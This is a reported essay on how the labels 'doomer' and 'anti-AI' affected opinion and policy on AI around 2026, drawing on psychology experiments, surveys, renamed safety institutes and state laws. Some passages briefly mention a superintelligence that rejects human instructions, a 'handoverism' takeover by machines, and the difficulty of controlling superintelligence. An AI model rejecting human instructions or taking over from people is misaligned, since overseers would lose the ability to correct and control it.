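He also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had paused the general release of new frontier models as well, until it was better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. This is the best evidence so far against the motive claim, since Anthropic lost time while its competitors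 kept working. It is not conclusive, because smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the delay, and a newly listed company may value a reputation for caution.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, called the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea and summed it up as "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He wrote that Amodei had spent pages on how to align AI and none on how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He also argued that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow would let those companies write the rules.

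Altman and Greg Brockman responded to the essay within hours with their own proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI had also begun to allow embedded evaluators in some form. No political group had yet campaigned against Altman as the face of doom, though he was now proposing limits on the technology itself.

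Meanwhile, people more worried about AI than Amodei were also attacking him, accusing Anthropic of "handoverism", a plan to let superintelligent machines take over from human beings. Amodei replied at length in late November, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196*. Sacks made a similar complaint in remarks that circulated on 1 December. He said his "biggest worry" was a company that trains a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein".

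## What the label does to opinion and policy

Trump's allies repeatedly called Dario Amodei a doomer in September 2026, presumably because they expected the word to harm him. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether "doomer" or "anti-AI" has this effect. But psychologists have tested accusations and insults in other disputes, and some kinds of attack worked far better than others.

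### Attacks on a scientist

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on scientists with attacks on their evidence. The researchers showed 439 college students twelve unfamiliar scientific claims, mixed with twelve others to hide the study's purpose. One claim was that a Dr. Martinez had found that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Each student saw six of the claims alone and six with a criticism attached, then rated every claim on a six-point scale. The researchers measured how much less convincing a claim became when a criticism followed it. They repeated the experiment with 199 American adults.

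| What people read after the claim | Change among students | Change among adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a basic flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist had fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist had fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
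| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The two attacks on the scientist's competence had effects too small to distinguish from zero. The other four damaged the claim about equally, so learning that the scientist had taken money from the foot powder's maker hurt the claim about as much as learning that the study was flawed.

If the same holds for AI, claims about advocates' motives should do more harm than the word "doomer". Calling someone a doomer mainly criticises her judgement, much like calling a scientist sloppy. David Sacks, by contrast, alleged a financial interest when he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy".

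But nobody in the experiment had a prior opinion about Dr. Martinez, and he had no chance to reply. Many Americans already have views on AI and on the people who sell it. Safety advocates also make the same accusation against investors such as Marc Andreessen.

### Names for an idea

"Conspiracy theory" is a closer parallel to "doomer", because people often use it to dismiss a claim without examining it. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), Wood expected the term to make claims less believable. He asked 150 Americans to rate 15 speculative claims, such as that the government secretly carries out terrorism on its own soil, and five descriptions of real plots. He called all of them "conspiracy theories" for some participants and "ideas" for the rest. The speculative claims scored 2.46 out of 5 in both groups. The real plots scored 3.34 as conspiracy theories and 3.23 as ideas, a difference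 that chance could easily explain.

Those participants might already have made up their minds, so Wood invented a Canadian political scandal and showed 802 Americans a mock news article about it. The headline mentioned "Conspiracy Theories" for half of them and "Corruption Allegations" for the other half. The two groups rated the accusations 4.81 and 4.89 out of 7, respectively. The difference was again not significant, although the sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a small one.

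Wood suggested that films have made conspiracy theories seem romantic, or that people now call so much ordinary suspicion of politicians a "conspiracy theory" that the term has lost its force. "Doomer" may be losing its force in the same way, since Andreessen applied it even to people who worry about unemployment.

*Is the label 'conspiracy theory' a cause or a consequence of disbelief* replicated Wood's null result with 170 people. It then found support for the reverse explanation, that people call a claim a conspiracy theory because they already disbelieve it. By analogy, someone who calls Amodei a doomer may have already rejected his argument.

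Open ridicule may work better than a bare label. In a later survey of 1,000 Americans, far fewer people endorsed the idea of a plot to kill President Kennedy when the question called it "just another conspiracy theory". However, that version also called the belief unjustified, and agreeing with it meant rejecting the plot. Some people agree with any survey statement, so the ridicule may not explain the whole difference.

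All these experiments measured what people would say anonymously. A civil servant who thinks AI is dangerous may still avoid saying so in a meeting where her minister has just laughed at "doomers". Nobody has measured that effect for AI.

### Stereotypes of activists

A label might also put people off joining a cause without changing their opinions. In 2013 Nadia Bashir of the University of Toronto and her colleagues published five studies of how people see feminists and environmentalists. The participants, from Canada and the United States, tended to picture activists as militant and eccentric.

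*Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) describes a study in which 89 students read a profile of a journalist, then an article about women's rights that she had supposedly written. The profiles included a "typical" feminist, who took part in rallies, and an "atypical" one, who raised money for feminist causes at social events. Students who thought the typical feminist had written the article were less inclined to get involved themselves, apparently because they saw her as militant and eccentric. A study of environmentalism with 140 Americans gave a similar result, and participants' reluctance to be associated with the activist also played a part. *Haters* (University of Toronto, 2013) quotes Bashir's caution that the research concerns how other people perceive activists "rather than how they actually are".

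This could help explain why most Americans want rules for AI but few join protests. If the public pictures doomers as people who shout outside offices, someone who agrees with them may still stay home. But Bashir's participants were reacting to what an activist did, not to what a critic called her. They also reported their intentions, which are a poor guide to whether people attend meetings.

### Experiments about AI

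The closest large experiment on AI tested political speeches rather than labels. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, which has not been peer-reviewed, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about AI and automation, or no statement.

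The pessimistic statement raised support for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the balanced and optimistic statements each lowered the share of people willing to sign a petition on the subject by about 3 points. Almost 43 percent of all participants said they would sign one, and only about 3 percent did.

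The statements also brought people's views closer together, because those who started out hopeful were moved more by the pessimistic statement, and those who started out worried by the optimistic one. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to argue about AI in public. But the politicians in the experiment gave reasons and belonged to no named party, whereas in a real campaign a voter may hear only that a particular party calls a candidate a "doomer".

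*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Each respondent read about a Democratic or a Republican candidate with one position on AI and said whether they would be more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone warn that people's reports of how they would vote deserve some scepticism, and protecting children is an unusually popular reason for regulation.

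Toscano and Stone call positions such as support for a liability law "anti-AI", although such a law leaves the technology on sale. If voters reward these positions, the label may help the politicians it is meant to hurt. Some respondents complained that the survey favored AI, and one called it "clearly biased pro-AI". Of the quotations that the survey presented without naming the speakers, Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a "moral obligation" had the least support, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing. In 2026 "pro-AI" may have been a more damaging description than "anti-AI", but nobody has tested that either.

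Another survey, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than others to want AI systems moderated, for example for safety or to reduce bias. It describes this as consistent with voters taking cues from their parties, but a survey taken once cannot distinguish people who follow their party from people who chose it because they already agreed with it. An experiment registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, scheduled for August to November 2026, asked participants to think about one side of their identity, such as their economic position, before dividing $100 among four organisations, but it did not test the effect of calling someone anti-AI.

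### Vance's speech and the renamed institutes

Governments changed how they talked about AI safety. At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He wanted to talk about opportunity instead, and said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that large companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors.

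Vance's phrase "hand-wringing" is a claim about attitude, and his remark about large companies is a claim about motive. But he also said that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window", and he did not call anyone anti-AI.

Within four months of each other, Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

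| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the announcement | 14 February 2025 | 3 June 2025 |
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Reason officials gave | A sharper focus on serious risks to security, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime | An end to limits on innovators, while protecting national security |
| What changed | No focus on bias or freedom of speech; a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office | More attention to foreign AI systems, and to resisting foreign regulation of American companies |
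| What continued | Tests of dangerous capabilities and research on keeping AI under control | Voluntary agreements with AI companies, and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change", which was only partly true because bias was no longer among its concerns. But it kept studying the dangers that people called "doomers" usually warn about. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, which suggests that it had not given up alignment to avoid sounding alarmist.

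The American change was more hostile to earlier policy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In March, Wired had reported that new instructions to the institute's outside research partners left out "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and that the partners were asked to reduce ideological bias. Yet the renamed centre was still supposed to test whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon.

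Britain announced a new name for its AI institute three days after Vance spoke, but his rhetoric is not the only plausible reason for the change. The British government may have wanted to please Washington, but it had also made economic growth its priority and had published a plan for AI "opportunities" in January. The vocabulary had begun to change before Trump returned to office. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was the AI Safety Summit, and in 2024 France chose the name AI Action Summit for the Paris meeting.

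In the United States, voters had elected a president who promised to repeal his predecessor's order on AI, and he did so on taking office. His officials would probably have reorganised the institute whatever anyone called its supporters. As in the research on conspiracy theories, the insult may have followed from a decision already made. Stronger evidence that the label changed policy would be a memo or testimony from an official who dropped a safety project because he feared looking like a doomer, but none has come to light.

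### Laws passed despite the label

The label did not prevent several states from passing AI laws, though it should have worked best in the states, where the industry fought hardest. New laws took effect in California, Illinois and Texas on 1 January 2026. One was California's SB 53, the successor to the bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Another California law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. The Illinois law forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring. The law in Texas, which has a Republican governor and legislature, bans systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime.

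These laws are weaker evidence than their number suggests. People mostly use "doomer" for those who fear catastrophe, and someone can object to a biased hiring program without fearing extinction. The Illinois, Texas and chatbot laws are therefore poor tests of whether the label works. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are better tests, because both concern catastrophic risks and their supporters had faced the label for years. Both became law, but in weaker forms than their sponsors first wanted.

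It is hard to tell whether the label frightened legislators into accepting weaker bills, as a critic of it could argue. Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, and lobbying about costs and liability would have weakened the bills anyway. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare similar bills in several states, including some that opponents attacked as the work of doomers and some that they fought only on cost.

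Attacks of this kind may even help their targets, as Alex Bores's allies believe happened to him.

### Politicisation

The label may slowly turn concern about AI into a mark of party membership. Critch and Krueger's 2020 paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, lists damage to the discussion of existential safety among hazardous social conditions, alongside races between developers and mass unemployment. They thought politicisation was one way that discussion could fail.

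Bristow and colleagues explain that when people sort themselves into groups that disagree about everything, each group can more easily stereotype the other and hears fewer people with mixed opinions. Each group also loses "surprising validators", people who make one side's view credible to the other. They cite climate change and Covid-19 as cases in which division weakened the public response. On AI, Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon are surprising validators, since Republicans who would ignore a warning from Bernie Sanders may listen to them.

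General concern about AI had not split along party lines in the United States by late 2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reported that nearly identical shares of each party were more concerned than excited, though the parties differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, two-thirds of them thought the government had done too little about AI, with almost no difference between the parties. The parties differed by 65 to 76 points on most other subjects in the survey.

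The same survey found larger differences on more specific questions. Among Democrats, 57 percent opposed new data centres in their area, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to worry about losing their jobs or hours to AI (37 percent, compared with 21 percent of Republicans). More of the Republicans were not working, but the gap is no smaller among working respondents.

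Democrats and Republicans have moved furthest apart in their opinions of AI companies. The Washington Times (2026), citing the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, reports that the two groups viewed the companies about equally in 2024. By May 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, and Republicans had grown more positive. This fits the theory that voters follow their leaders, since Trump has embraced the industry. But Democrats may also have judged the companies by their actions, including their work with his administration. The poll cannot separate these explanations, and neither requires the word "doomer" to have influenced opinion.

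Support for rules still crosses party lines. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, June 2026) reported large majorities for stronger rules among both Democrats and Republicans, in a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation. The Toscano and Stone survey, which comes from a conservative institute, had similar results. So opinion has become politicised on companies and data centres, but not yet on whether the government should do more.

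Political professionals are working on that question too. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (March 2026) attacked a survey by Blue Rose Research that linked AI to the cost of living. ITIF called the survey a "Democratic Party messaging document" because its last slide identified the AI messages that most increased support for Democrats. If ITIF described the slide correctly, the complaint about the pollster's purpose was fair. But hearing that worry about AI is a Democratic message gives Republicans a reason unrelated to AI itself to stop worrying.

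That would be an especially poor outcome because evidence could partly settle the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments guests made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic, and compared the reasoning on each side. The guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and what would cause what, and much less about values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligence, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They differ on how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

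The study suggests that "doomer" and "anti-AI" misdescribe the disagreement, which is about what will happen rather than about who likes technology. However, the podcast guests in the study are not typical voters, and people do not always state their real reasons.

### Changes of wording

Advocates have also changed their own wording. The coalition that Bannon joined in March 2026 called its declaration "pro-human". Brad Carson, who helped found the super PAC network that supported Bores, also runs a group called Americans for Responsible Innovation. All sides now use the word "innovation", which also appears in the names of a political group attacking safety advocates, the American government's renamed institute and ITIF.

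Some campaigners don't raise extinction until their listeners are ready for it, as in the messages that Engagious tested in August. The attack on Hugging Face made a clear difference to how plausible a catastrophe seemed, though the researchers had not expected to need a real example of harm. The script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

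Other groups have changed who delivers the message. ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence, and all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. One video it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored had 1.8 million. The newspaper describes this as a new strategy for a movement whose donors had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions. If Bashir's results apply here, a popular science presenter may persuade people who would avoid a typical activist.

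It is hard to show that the label caused any of this. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, gave a different reason, "this massive awareness gap with the public". Trippenbach and colleagues preferred emphasizing jobs and children over extinction because of their test results.

The best testimony that ridicule keeps people quiet is older and comes from researchers. In their preface, Critch and Krueger offered four reasons why they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. One was that the idea had first become popular as science fiction and that recent press reports had relied on sensational versions of it, which they called "a deterrent for some academics". They did not say how many academics were deterred, and they were describing embarrassment at films and headlines more than fear of a political insult. By 2023 hundreds of researchers were willing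 to sign a public statement about extinction, so the deterrent had weakened even as the insults became more common.

A change of wording can also mislead. "Security" describes threats from criminals or foreign governments better than it describes a program that unintentionally treats job applicants unfairly, and the British institute dropped its focus on bias when it took the new name. "Pro-human" suggests that people who want faster AI are against human beings, which is no fairer to most of them than "anti-AI" is to most safety advocates.
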